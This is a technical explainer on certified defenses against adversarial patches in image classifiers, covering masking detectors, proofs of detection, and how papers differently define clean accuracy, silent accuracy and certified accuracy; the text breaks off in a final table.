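# Measuring certified patch detection: clean accuracy, certified accuracy and false alert rates

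## How patch detection by masking works and what it guarantees

Certified patch detection protects image classifiers, which give pictures labels such as "ship" or "stop sign", against adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a bounded region, anywhere in an image, whose pixels an attacker can set to any values. The detector covers parts of the image in turn, classifies each covered copy and compares the labels. If they disagree, it raises an alert, which means it withholds its label because the image may contain a patch. For many images, a short proof shows that no patch up to a given size can produce a wrong label without also producing an alert. Researchers report these detectors' performance as percentages, chiefly clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the false alert rate, where "clean" describes an image with no patch.

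### The attack and the threat model

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled a new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Most earlier attacks altered every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. A patch alters only a few pixels but can change them by any amount, and the attacker can make it without knowing the scene, lighting or camera angle.

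Two early defenses tried to locate the suspicious part of an image or smooth it away. Chiang and colleagues broke both, according to *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020). Certified defenses avoid this contest between attackers and defenders by starting from a threat model, an exact statement of what the attacker can do, and proving a result about every attack that fits it.

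In the usual threat model, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, set out in full, the attacker chooses one square of at most *p* × *p* pixels, puts it anywhere on the image and gives its pixels any values. Pixels outside the square keep their values. The attacker also knows the whole defense, including the classifier's internal weights, the positions of the masks and the rule for raising an alert. In symbols, a patched version of the clean image *x* has the form

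*x′* = (1 − *P*) ⊙ *x* + *P* ⊙ *z*,

where *P* is a grid with ones inside the square and zeros elsewhere, *z* is any image at all, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patched version is harmful if the classifier gives it a wrong label. The attacker succeeds with a harmful version that triggers no alert.

Testing attacks cannot prove that none would succeed, because there are too many to try. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image at 784 positions. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, it has 256⁷⁵ possible contents at each position, a number with 181 digits.

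The threat model also excludes two stickers, a long thin strip, or a square larger than the defender assumed. Xiang and colleagues show that different masks can handle several patches or other shapes, but the defender must still fix a maximum size beforehand, and underestimating it undermines the guarantee. Most published defenses certify against a single patch of about 2% of the image. In their survey, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues point out that a sticker on a road sign takes up more of the image as a vehicle approaches.

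### Datasets and patch sizes

This research often uses four sets of labelled images. MNIST contains small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and trucks, with 10,000 images for testing. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 3,925 validation images. Researchers resize and crop images from both ImageNet and ImageNette to 224×224 pixels before classifying them.

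Papers usually state patch size as a share of the image's pixels, which is *p*²/*n*² for a patch of side *p* on an image of side *n*.

| Dataset | Image | Classes | Common patch | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 = 784 | 10 | 5×5 = 25 | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 = 1,024 | 10 | 5×5 = 25 | 2.4% |
| ImageNette | 224×224 = 50,176 | 10 | 32×32 = 1,024 | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | 224×224 = 50,176 | 1,000 | 32×32 = 1,024 | 2.0% |

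Enlarging an image doesn't change the share of it that a patch covers. Xiang and colleagues scale CIFAR-10 images up to 224×224 before classifying them, so a 5×5 patch becomes 35×35 but still covers 2.4% of the image. A 35-pixel-wide patch on CIFAR-10 in one paper can therefore be the same attack as a 5-pixel-wide patch in another. The share grows with the square of the patch's width, so a patch twice as wide covers four times as much of the image.

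### The strict agreement detector

The simplest detector of this kind, the strict agreement detector, alerts whenever any masked prediction differs from the prediction on the whole image. A masked prediction is the classifier's label for a copy of the image with one mask applied. The idea goes back to McCoyd and colleagues. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) formally define this version in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* and use it as the baseline for their own detector, HiCert.

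The procedure runs as follows.

1. Before use, the defender fixes a mask set: a collection of covering squares such that any allowed patch lies wholly under at least one of them.
2. When an image arrives, the classifier labels the whole image.
3. For each mask, the detector blanks out the pixels under the mask, and the classifier labels the result.
4. If every masked prediction equals the label of the whole image, the detector outputs that label. Otherwise it alerts.

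The mask set needs some care. A mask only slightly larger than the patch, moved one pixel at a time, would certainly cover every patch, but a 24×24 mask has about 40,000 positions on a 224×224 image, and each position costs a run of the classifier. Xiang and colleagues move the mask in larger steps and enlarge it to make up for the gaps. If successive masks start *s* pixels apart, a mask of side

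*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

is large enough. To see why, look at one direction only and take the last mask that starts at or before the patch's first pixel. The patch starts at most *s* − 1 pixels after that mask does, so it ends at most *s* − 1 + *p* pixels into the mask, which is exactly the mask's width. A final mask, flush with the edge of the image, takes care of patches near the border. The same reasoning applies to height.

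For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks of 9×9 pixels, with a step of 5 pixels. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses this set. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, the same formula with 36 masks gives masks of 64×64. Using fewer masks saves computing time, but each mask has to be larger, which makes it more likely to hide features needed for classification. For the 32×32 images in CIFAR-10, cutting the set from 36 masks to nine raises the area under each mask from 8% of the image to 19%.

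### Why a harmful patch must cause an alert

Let *f*(*x*) be the label the classifier gives to image *x*, *y* the true label, and *x*ₘ the image *x* with mask *m* applied. If *f*(*x*ₘ) = *y* for every mask *m* in the set, the strict agreement detector is guaranteed to alert on every harmful patched version of *x*.

1. Take any harmful patched version *x′*. By the definition of the mask set, some mask *k* covers the whole patch.
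2. The images *x* and *x′* differ only under the patch. Mask *k* blanks out that area in both, so *x*ₖ and *x′*ₖ are the same image, pixel for pixel.
3. The classifier gives identical images identical labels. Hence *f*(*x′*ₖ) = *f*(*x*ₖ) = *y*.
4. Since *x′* is harmful, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. The masked prediction for *k* therefore differs from the prediction on the whole image, and the detector alerts.

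The argument holds for any patch content, any level of attacker skill and any deterministic classifier. It holds even if the attacker controls every masked prediction in which part of the patch is visible, because it requires only one prediction that the attacker cannot affect. The attacker chooses where to place the patch, and therefore which mask hides it, so the condition must hold for every mask in the set.

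### An example with nine masks

For a 32×32 photograph and a patch of at most 5×5 pixels, using three mask positions in each direction gives a step of 10 pixels and masks of 14×14 pixels. With rows and columns numbered from 0, each mask covers pixels 0–13, 10–23 or 18–31 in each direction, which makes nine masks.

On the clean photograph, the classifier outputs "ship" for the whole image and all nine masked copies. Because the ten labels agree, the detector outputs "ship".

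An attacker now places a patch over rows 3–7 and columns 21–25 to make the classifier output "truck". Only the top right mask covers the whole patch. The top middle mask ends at column 23 and leaves two columns of the patch visible. Suppose the patch works as well as any patch could, so the classifier outputs "truck" for the unmasked image and for every masked copy in which any of the patch is visible. Each cell below gives the label for the clean photograph, then the label for the patched one.

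| | Mask on columns 0–13 | Mask on columns 10–23 | Mask on columns 18–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mask on rows 0–13** | ship / truck | ship / truck | ship / **ship** |
| **Mask on rows 10–23** | ship / truck | ship / truck | ship / truck |
| **Mask on rows 18–31** | ship / truck | ship / truck | ship / truck |

The model labels the whole patched image "truck" but the top right copy "ship", so the detector alerts. Redesigning the patch cannot change the label of the top right copy, because the mask there covers the whole patch. The attacker can avoid an alert only if the model also labels the whole image "ship", which is the correct label, so the attack fails.

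The outcome changes if the classifier labels even the clean photograph "truck" when the top right mask covers the ship's funnel. The attacker can then put the patch under that mask and try to make the classifier label the unmasked image and the other eight masked copies "truck" as well. If this works, all ten labels agree, and the detector outputs the wrong label with no alert. Zhou and colleagues show a case of this kind with a road sign. Their classifier labels a 50 km/h sign correctly without a mask but as 100 km/h under some masks, and a patched version of the sign passes the detector.

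Traffic signs are prone to this failure because a small symbol in the middle decides the class. Saxena and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network that labelled 97.9% of clean signs correctly. Masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. Their experiments concern a stricter guarantee than detection, but the result also limits detection. If one mask leads to a wrong label on 59% of the images, at most 41% can meet the condition of the proof.

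### The alert rule and the certificate

A certified detector consists of two procedures, and the reported percentages draw on both. The alert rule runs while the system is in use, on images of unknown origin and without access to their true labels. It compares the masked predictions with the prediction on the whole image. Researchers run the second procedure, the certificate, on a test set of clean images, comparing the masked predictions for each image with its true label.

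| | Alert rule | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | any image, clean or patched | a clean image and its true label |
| Condition | some masked prediction differs from the label of the whole image | every masked prediction equals the true label |
| Result | an alert | proof that every harmful patched version would trigger an alert |

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presents the detector and the certificate as separate algorithms, and only the certificate takes the true label as input. Its detector also uses the classifier's confidence, unlike the strict agreement detector.

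The certificate does not strictly require a correct label for the whole clean image, because the proof never uses that label. This rarely matters in practice. Of the 8,751 ImageNet images that their classifier mislabelled, Zhou and colleagues found only one for which all the masked predictions were correct.

A certificate applies only to a particular test image, not to the pictures that a deployed system receives. The share of certified images in a test set estimates how often the protection will hold on similar pictures, and Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee correctness for individual images "in the wild". The absence of an alert does not prove that a label is right either. The image may be clean but misclassified in the same way under every mask, or it may be a patched version of an image that never met the certificate's condition. Checking that condition with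 the predicted label in place of the unknown true one adds no information, because the condition then becomes the same as the one for not raising an alert.

A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists. McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many of the images they could not certify were safe. Zhou and colleagues later attacked the strict agreement detector with 32-pixel patches and defeated it on almost all the uncertified images they tried from ImageNet and from CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. On a set of German traffic signs, they succeeded with somewhat more than a quarter of the uncertified images they tried. The certificate therefore comes close to separating safe images from unsafe ones on ImageNet, but on traffic signs it excludes many images that withstood this attack.

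### Certified detection and certified recovery

Certified detection guarantees that every harmful patched version of a given clean image triggers an alert. It does not guarantee that the system returns a label, because an attacker can still use a patch to force an alert.

Certified recovery guarantees that the system outputs the correct label for every patched version of a given clean image. It does not allow an alert in place of the label.

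Papers differ on what certified detection must detect. Zhou and colleagues and Xiang and Mittal use the definition above, which concerns wrong labels. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) instead certifies an image when all its masked predictions agree with the classifier's label for the whole image, even if that label is wrong. This guarantees an alert whenever a patch changes the label. The two definitions differ only when the classifier mislabels the clean image. An attacker can then alter the image without changing the wrong label, and a detector guaranteed only to catch label changes may not raise an alert.

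Recovery requires more of the classifier than detection does. Disagreement among masked predictions shows that something is wrong, but not which mask hid the patch. To determine this, PatchCleanser applies a second mask on top of the first, and its certificate requires a correct label under every combination of two masks. With 36 masks, that means 666 correct predictions (630 for pairs of different masks and 36 for each mask paired with itself), compared with 36 for the strict agreement detector. A mask paired with itself is just a single mask, so any image that passes this test for recovery also passes the test for detection with the same mask set. Images that the classifier labels correctly under every single mask but not under every pair pass only the detection test.

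## Two meanings of clean accuracy

Researchers use "clean accuracy" for two percentages. Raw clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly, whether or not the detector alerts. Clean accuracy without false alert is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector doesn't flag. Several published comparison tables put both in one column.

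### The definitions and an example

For a test set of *N* clean images, with *f*(*x*) and *y* again the predicted and true labels, the definitions are:

raw clean accuracy = (number of images with *f*(*x*) = *y*) / *N*

clean accuracy without false alert = (number of images with *f*(*x*) = *y* and no alert) / *N*

The gap between them comes from false alerts, which are alerts on correctly labelled clean images. The false alert rate is the share of correctly labelled clean images that trigger one. If the classifier labels *C* images correctly and the detector alerts on *F* of those, then

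(*C* − *F*) / *N* = (*C* / *N*) × (1 − *F* / *C*).

In words, clean accuracy without false alert equals raw clean accuracy times one minus the false alert rate.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and the detector alerts on 120 of those 800. Raw clean accuracy is 80% and the false alert rate is 15%. The other 680 correctly labeled images raise no alert, so clean accuracy without false alert is 68%, or 80% × 0.85. For the strict agreement detector on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues measured a raw clean accuracy of 82.5% and a false alert rate of 16.0%, which gives a clean accuracy without false alert of 69.3%.

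Alerts on mislabelled images affect neither figure, because those images already count as failures in both. If the detector in the example also alerts on 150 of the 200 mislabelled images, it withholds 150 wrong labels, but the two accuracies stay at 80% and 68%.

Raw clean accuracy measures only the classifier. If the detector alerted on every image, raw clean accuracy would stay at 80%, but the system would never output a label, so clean accuracy without false alert would be zero.

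### Which meaning each paper uses

The earliest detectors return either a label or an alert, and their designers counted an alert on a clean image as a failure. Minority Reports, by McCoyd and colleagues, declines to classify an image that it flags as malicious, and they call this a false positive when the image is clean. PatchGuard++, by Xiang and Mittal, gives no formula for clean accuracy, but its results show that an alert on a clean image counts as an error. PatchGuard++ ignores any masked prediction whose confidence is below a threshold, τ. Xiang and Mittal report that clean accuracy drops when τ is lowered and more predictions count. This drop must come from alerts, because τ does not affect the label of the whole image.

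*ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also gives no formula for clean accuracy. Its detector keeps only the strongest signals in an early layer of the network. One table lists "model" accuracy and "clean" accuracy separately. For a patch covering 1% of the image, one setting has a model accuracy of 75.0% and a clean accuracy of 62.8%. Because both figures are for the same network, the lower one must take account of the detector's decisions.

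In their PatchCensor paper, Huang and colleagues define clean accuracy as the classifier's accuracy "without considering verification", and they caution in a footnote that this differs from earlier work on certified detection. They chose this definition to show how pre-training affects the underlying classifier. They also claim as an advantage that PatchCensor has the same clean accuracy as the unprotected classifier. But under their definition, this is true of any detector that leaves the classifier's label unchanged, no matter how often it alerts.

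Later papers followed Huang and colleagues. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) reports the accuracy of its base network, 83.66%, without a formula. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and the HiCert paper (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) give formulas that leave out alerts.

| Detector | Source | Meaning of "clean accuracy" | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports | McCoyd and colleagues | without false alert | an image judged malicious gets no label; the CrossCert paper confirms the meaning |
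| PatchGuard++ | Xiang and Mittal | without false alert | the figure changes with the threshold |
| ScaleCert | Han and colleagues | without false alert | a separate, higher "model" accuracy; the CrossCert paper confirms the meaning |
| PatchCensor | Huang and colleagues | raw | formula and footnote |
| ViP | Li and colleagues | raw | the figure is the base network's accuracy |
| CrossCert | Zhou and colleagues | raw | formula |
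| HiCert | Zhou and colleagues | raw | formula |

When a paper gives no formula for clean accuracy, checking whether it changes with the patch size can help show which meaning the paper uses. Larger patches call for larger masks, which cause more alerts but don't change the classifier's label for the whole image. ScaleCert's clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 62.8% for patches covering 1% of the image to 58.5% for 2% and 56.4% for 3%, while ViP's is 83.66% for all three sizes.

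Small changes are less informative because some researchers retrain the classifier for each patch size. CrossCert's raw clean accuracy also varies slightly, between 81.55% and 81.79%. CrossCert takes its label from PatchCleanser, whose masks depend on the patch size.

### Comparison tables that mix the two

Li and colleagues compare ViP with two earlier detectors on ImageNet, for patches covering 2% of the image. They report accuracies of 83.66% for ViP, 61.6% for PatchGuard++ and 58.5% for ScaleCert. ViP's figure is raw clean accuracy, which is calculated without regard to alerts. The other two are clean accuracy without false alert, so an alert on a clean image counts as a failure. The 25-percentage-point gap between ViP and ScaleCert therefore overstates ViP's lead. A public leaderboard maintained by Xiang, a co-author of PatchGuard++ and PatchCleanser, lists both measures for ViP and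 ScaleCert. ViP leads by about 11 points in raw clean accuracy (83.7% against 73%) and by about 16 points in clean accuracy without false alert (74.6% against 58.5%).

Mixing the two meanings can also reverse a ranking. Han and colleagues and Li and colleagues both present a small gap between clean and certified accuracy as an achievement. Certified accuracy is the share of clean test images that have both a correct label and a certificate. In the published figures, the gap is 3.1 points for ScaleCert and 9.1 for ViP, so ScaleCert seems to do better. If raw clean accuracy is used for both, the gap is about 18 points for ScaleCert and still 9.1 for ViP.

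In the CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the papers on Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert used the same metric names but excluded clean images that triggered warnings. They still followed earlier practice and copied the older figures into their own tables, and they explained the difference in a later section on threats to validity. A reader who sees only their CIFAR-10 table finds PatchGuard++ at 78.2% and ScaleCert at 78.9%, next to PatchCensor and ViP at 98.7%.

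Huang and colleagues instead listed PatchGuard++ with a single clean accuracy for all thresholds, as Zhou and colleagues later did in the HiCert paper. The table below compares those figures with the ones Xiang and Mittal originally reported, for patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

| PatchGuard++ threshold τ | ImageNet, Xiang and Mittal | ImageNet, Huang and colleagues | ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues (HiCert) | CIFAR-10, Xiang and Mittal | CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues |
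|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 62.96% | 62.9% | 84.8% | 91.32% |
| 0.7 | 62.7% | 62.96% | 62.9% | 82.5% | 91.32% |
| 0.6 | 62.1% | 62.96% | 62.9% | 80.2% | 91.32% |
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 62.96% | 62.9% | 78.0% | 91.32% |

The constant figures are almost certainly raw clean accuracies. Xiang's leaderboard lists 63% for the same network without a defense. Zhou and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues as their source. According to Huang and colleagues' caption, the PatchGuard++ numbers were copied from the original paper, but neither 62.96% nor 91.32% appears in Xiang and Mittal's results. The ImageNet figures agree at τ = 0.8 because PatchGuard++ raises almost no false alerts at that setting, so the two definitions give nearly the same result.

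Replacing the original figures with a constant hides the trade-off in lowering the threshold. On CIFAR-10, going from τ = 0.8 to τ = 0.5 raises PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy by 7.4 points, from 68.9% to 76.3%, and lowers its clean accuracy without false alert by 6.8 points. In Huang and colleagues' table, the same gain appears with no drop in clean accuracy. The table also lists 92.5% clean accuracy for three Minority Reports settings with certified accuracies of 43.8%, 62.1% and 77.6%, whereas Xiang and Mittal list clean accuracies of 92.4%, 90.6% and 78.8% for those settings.

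Huang and colleagues give no clean accuracy for ScaleCert, saying they could not find a figure corresponding to its best certified accuracy. Han and colleagues' main table lists a clean accuracy next to each certified accuracy, but those figures count alerts as failures, so they would not have fitted in a column of raw figures.

According to a footnote in the HiCert paper, the two main tables in the published version of the PatchCensor paper gave results for different metrics under the same names, and Huang and colleagues corrected this in an updated white paper. Zhou and colleagues do not specify which metrics the tables confused, but they use only the updated figures. They also found an inconsistency that remained after the update. For German traffic signs, PatchCensor's main table gives a clean accuracy of 99.89% and a certified accuracy of 83.71%, but the more detailed results elsewhere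 in the paper give 97.1% and 70.3%, which Zhou and colleagues used. Anyone who quotes PatchCensor's results therefore needs to state the version and table.

### The leaderboard's two columns

Xiang's leaderboard lists both figures, which avoids the ambiguity. It covers ImageNet classifiers attacked with one square patch that takes up 2% of the image. "Clean accuracy" there means the accuracy of the defended model, so an alert on a clean image counts as a failure for a detector. "Vanilla clean accuracy" means the accuracy of the same kind of model without the defense. For detectors that leave the classifier's label unchanged, this is raw clean accuracy.

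Xiang lists most detectors at three thresholds, and only the defended clean accuracy changes between them. One entry combines Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's masks. Its vanilla clean accuracy is 84.8% at all three thresholds, while its defended clean accuracy is 84.7% at the high threshold, 81.8% at the middle one and 74.3% at the low one.

At the low threshold, clean accuracy equals certified accuracy because both count the same images. The detector then behaves like the strict agreement detector, for which a correctly labelled clean image has a certificate exactly when it triggers no alert. This is why Xiang lists ViP at 74.6% for both, although the ViP paper reports a clean accuracy of 83.66%.

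The leaderboard has a separate list for recovery methods, which never alert. PatchCleanser's best-performing version has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a vanilla clean accuracy of 84.8%. The two differ because PatchCleanser sometimes changes the label of a clean image from right to wrong. The formula linking the two clean accuracies through the false alert rate therefore does not apply to recovery methods.

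The definition matters when researchers compare detection with recovery. Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports and PatchCleanser with the same masks and found that both certified about 60% of ImageNet images when their clean accuracy was around 84%. This comparison makes sense only if alerts count as failures. With raw clean accuracy, Minority Reports would score 84.8% at every threshold, including the one where it certifies 74.3% of images, so it would seem better than PatchCleanser on both measures.

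### Accuracy among images without an alert

Two other measures sound like clean accuracy but leave out every image that triggers an alert. In the HiCert paper, Zhou and colleagues define silent accuracy as

silent accuracy = (number of images with *f*(*x*) = *y* and no alert) / (number of images with no alert).

Silent accuracy has the same numerator as clean accuracy without false alert, but a smaller denominator because it counts only images with no alert. In the earlier example, the detector raises no alert on 680 correctly labelled images and 50 mislabelled ones. Silent accuracy is therefore 680/730, or 93%, while clean accuracy without false alert is 68%. Multiplying silent accuracy by the share of images with no alert (here 73%) gives clean accuracy without false alert.

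Silent accuracy is useful to someone who acts only on labels that come without an alert, because it estimates how often those labels are right on clean images. Unlike both clean accuracies, it rises when a detector withholds a wrong label. It does not show how many labels the detector withholds in total. The next table, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' results on ImageNet, compares detectors that share one classifier with a raw clean accuracy of 82.5%. HiCert and PatchGuard++ both use a confidence threshold, but raising it produces more alerts in HiCert and fewer in PatchGuard++.

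| Detector | Images with no alert | Silent accuracy | Clean accuracy without false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.9 | 99.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| Strict agreement | 75.9% | 91.3% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 65.1% | 94.3% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 43.5% | 97.5% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 13.9% | 98.6% | 13.7% |

From the top row to the bottom row, silent accuracy rises by 16 points while clean accuracy without false alert falls by almost 69. HiCert at τ = 0.9 has the highest silent accuracy because it alerts on 86% of clean images and outputs labels only for the other 14%, on which the classifier is most consistent and confident.

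Huang and colleagues evaluate PatchCensor with a similar measure, the accuracy in the trusted subset, which contains the images that PatchCensor certifies. PatchCensor raises no alert on these images and alerts on all others, so for this detector the measure is the same as silent accuracy.

One experiment tested how the defenses cope with small objects by shrinking the pictures in CIFAR-10 and padding them back to their original size. At full size, PatchCensor raised alerts on 11% of the images and was right on 99.83% of the rest, the trusted subset. Shrinking the pictures from 32×32 to 20×20 pixels tripled the alerts to 33% of the images, but accuracy on the trusted subset barely changed, falling to 99.75%.

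Huang and colleagues calculated the same measure for De-randomized Smoothing, a recovery method that votes among predictions from small parts of an image. Its trusted subset contains the images on which the winning label leads by enough votes for a certificate. On the 20×20 pictures, its accuracy on this subset was 83%, but the subset contained only 1.24% of the images.

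## What certified accuracy counts and how it depends on patch size

Certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images that also have a certificate, so it measures protection against patches, unlike either kind of clean accuracy. Every certificate assumes a maximum patch size, and a certified accuracy has meaning only when that size is stated.

### The definition

Let *A*ₚ(*x*) be the set of all patched versions of an image *x* with a patch of at most *p* × *p* pixels. Certified detection guarantees that

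for every *x′* in *A*ₚ(*x*), if *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, the detector alerts on *x′*.

A certificate for *p* proves this statement for one image. In the form that Zhou and colleagues use,

certified accuracy at *p* = (number of images with *f*(*x*) = *y* and a certificate for *p*) / *N*.

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that pass in the worst case, meaning against the most damaging patch in the most damaging position. Each image either passes or fails. With the strict agreement detector, an image that the classifier labels correctly under 35 of 36 masks counts as a failure, the same as one it labels correctly under none.

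Average accuracy under masks is therefore a poor guide to certified accuracy. Suppose each of 36 masks causes an error on 2% of images, so the classifier is right on 98% of masked copies. If all the masks cause errors on the same images, 98% of images pass the check. If no two masks cause an error on the same image, 72% of images fail and 28% pass.

### A lower bound on protection

Zhou and colleagues explain that certificates from these detectors are sound, meaning that every certified image has the guaranteed protection, but incomplete, meaning that some protected images get no certificate. The check assumes that an attacker can set every masked prediction in which part of the patch is visible, but real patches may not have that much power over the classifier. The only complete detector they know of is a trivial one that alerts on every image. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound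 on the share of images that are labelled correctly and protected.

Real attacks give an upper bound on the share of protected images, because an image is unprotected if any harmful version of it gets past the detector. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each of three datasets, using 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start, and checked after each step whether the detector had missed a harmful version. With 32-pixel patches on German traffic signs, they defeated the strict agreement detector on 6.8% of the images, while 25.7% of the full test set had no certificate. The true share of protected signs is therefore between about 74% and 93%. The attack tried only to fool the classifier, so one that also tried to avoid alerts could lower the upper figure.

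Han and colleagues also call ScaleCert's certified accuracy a lower bound, but Zhou and colleagues argue that its guarantee is weaker than the others because an attacker might still break the step that discards weak signals. If they are right, ScaleCert's figure is not a strict lower bound.

### Why the guarantee is statistical

Huang and colleagues conclude that PatchCensor and all earlier certified detectors offer only a statistical guarantee for images in deployment, because certificates exist only for test images with known labels. Their example is a photograph of a mud turtle. On the clean photograph, PatchCensor's classifier gave 69 votes to "mud turtle" and 53 to "terrapin", a similar animal. The whole-image label was correct, but the votes disagreed, so the photograph had no certificate. After an attacker added a patch, all 122 votes went to "terrapin", so the patched photograph passed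 PatchCensor's check with the wrong label.

Huang and colleagues state the guarantee for a distribution of images, *D*. With probability θ, an image drawn from *D* is labeled correctly and no allowed attack can make its label wrong without being detected. They estimate θ by the certified accuracy on clean test images. For an individual certified test image, the guarantee is not probabilistic, which is why Zhou and colleagues call the same kind of certificate deterministic.

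The estimate has sampling error. For a certified accuracy of 69.3%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and about 4 points on a sample of 500.

A larger source of error is the assumption that images in use resemble the test images. The attacker chooses where to put the patch, and often also which object to put it on. Someone who knows the classifier and the masks can photograph many road signs, find one without a certificate and attack only that one, so θ overstates the protection against such an attacker. Huang and colleagues argue that the remaining failures come from the classifier's own mistakes, which the attacker does not control. That is true of the decisive masked prediction, since the mask hides the patch, but not of the choice of object and patch location.

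### Wrong labels and changed labels

Certified detection can target wrong labels, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, or changed labels, *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Zhou and colleagues list Minority Reports, PatchGuard++, ScaleCert and their own HiCert under the wrong-label target, and PatchCensor and ViP under the changed-label target. Their earlier CrossCert paper also belongs in the changed-label group.

Researchers who use the changed-label target treat an unchanged label as a failed attack. Li and colleagues prove that ViP detects an attack on a certified image unless the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, in which case they consider it "harmless". Huang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as any label other than the true one, but their proof shows only that an undetected patch does not change the classifier's label.

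The table uses a photograph of a fox to show where the targets differ. It lists the possible outcomes for the strict agreement detector when the classifier confuses foxes only with dogs.

| Label of the whole clean image | Labels of the masked copies | Alert on the clean image | Certified against wrong labels | Certified against changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | all fox | no | yes | yes |
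| fox | at least one dog | yes | no | no |
| dog | all dog | no | no | yes |
| dog | some fox, some dog | yes | no | no |
| dog | all fox | yes | yes | no |

In the third row, an attacker can add a patch that leaves the wrong label unchanged and triggers no alert. This is a failure only under the wrong-label target.

Zhou and colleagues describe a more worrying case, which corresponds to the fourth row. A classifier mistakes a cliff warning sign for a "no limit" sign, but the masked predictions disagree, so the detector alerts. An attacker then adds a patch that makes them all agree on "no limit". This does not count as an attack under the changed-label target because the label stays the same, but the patch removes the alert that protected the driver.

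Both targets give the same certified accuracy, because they differ only on mislabelled images, which certified accuracy leaves out. They part ways on the certified ratio, which drops the requirement of a correct label:

certified ratio = (number of images with a certificate) / *N*.

For the strict agreement detector on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues report a certified ratio of 69.3%, equal to its certified accuracy. They count certificates against wrong labels, which the detector can give to almost no mislabelled images. Another 6.6% of the images are mislabelled without an alert because all their masked predictions agree on the same wrong label. Under the changed-label target, these images also count as certified, which raises the ratio to 75.9% with the same classifier, masks and alerts.

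The difference between the percentage of images certified and the certified accuracy depends on how often the classifier is wrong. For patches covering 2% of the image, Huang and colleagues report that PatchCensor certifies 73.5% of all ImageNet images but has a certified accuracy of 67.2%. On CIFAR-10, where their classifier is right on almost 99% of images, the two figures are 90.3% and 90.1%.

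The changed-label target separates the patch's effect from errors the classifier would have made anyway. Zhou and colleagues object that it underestimates attackers, who may know the true label and exploit an existing mistake. For a system that acts on the label, their objection outweighs that advantage, because a wrong label without an alert is equally dangerous whether or not a patch caused it. A certified ratio that includes unanimous mistakes therefore should not be read as a measure of safety.

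### Whether a certified image may trigger an alert

The definition of certified detection covers only alerts on patched images and doesn't specify whether the detector may also alert on the clean image. According to Zhou and colleagues, ScaleCert and PatchGuard++ require the detector not to alert on any certified clean image, while their own definition does not require this.

Whether certified accuracy includes images that trigger an alert makes no difference for the strict agreement detector, because it never alerts on a correctly labelled image with a certificate. For other detectors, the choice matters a great deal. A detector that alerts on every image satisfies the definition for every image, so its certified accuracy equals the classifier's raw clean accuracy if images with alerts count, and zero if they don't. HiCert lies between these extremes because it alerts on many of the images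 it certifies.

Zhou and colleagues' CrossCert paper introduces a guarantee that also rules out alerts on patched images. It calls an image "certifiably unwavering" if every patched version keeps the clean image's label and triggers no alert. The strict agreement detector has no comparable guarantee. CrossCert runs two different recovery methods and alerts when they disagree or when either method cannot confirm its label. If both methods are certified to recover the same label, no allowed patch can make them disagree. Up to 44.7% of images in ImageNet, 52.5% in CIFAR-100 and 78.8% in CIFAR-10 meet this condition with a correct label.

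### Why larger patches need larger masks

At least one mask must cover the whole patch, so larger patches need larger masks. How much larger depends on the mask set. Zhou and colleagues use 36 masks at every patch size, with their width and spacing set by the formula *m* = *p* + *s* − 1, where *m* is the mask width, *p* is the patch width and *s* is the stride between mask positions.

PatchCensor's classifier is a vision transformer, which divides a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide. Huang and colleagues mask part of the image by making the network ignore a block of these squares, rather than by blanking out pixels. A patch up to 16 pixels wide can straddle two squares in each direction, so the block must be at least 2×2 squares. For a patch *p* pixels wide, they use a block of ⌈*p*/16⌉ + 1 squares in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and move it one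 square at a time.

The next table gives the mask sizes that follow from these two rules.

| Patch width | Patch's share of the image | Mask width, 36-mask set | Share hidden | Mask width, PatchCensor | Share hidden | PatchCensor masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.5% | 50 pixels | 5.0% | 32 pixels | 2.0% | 169 |
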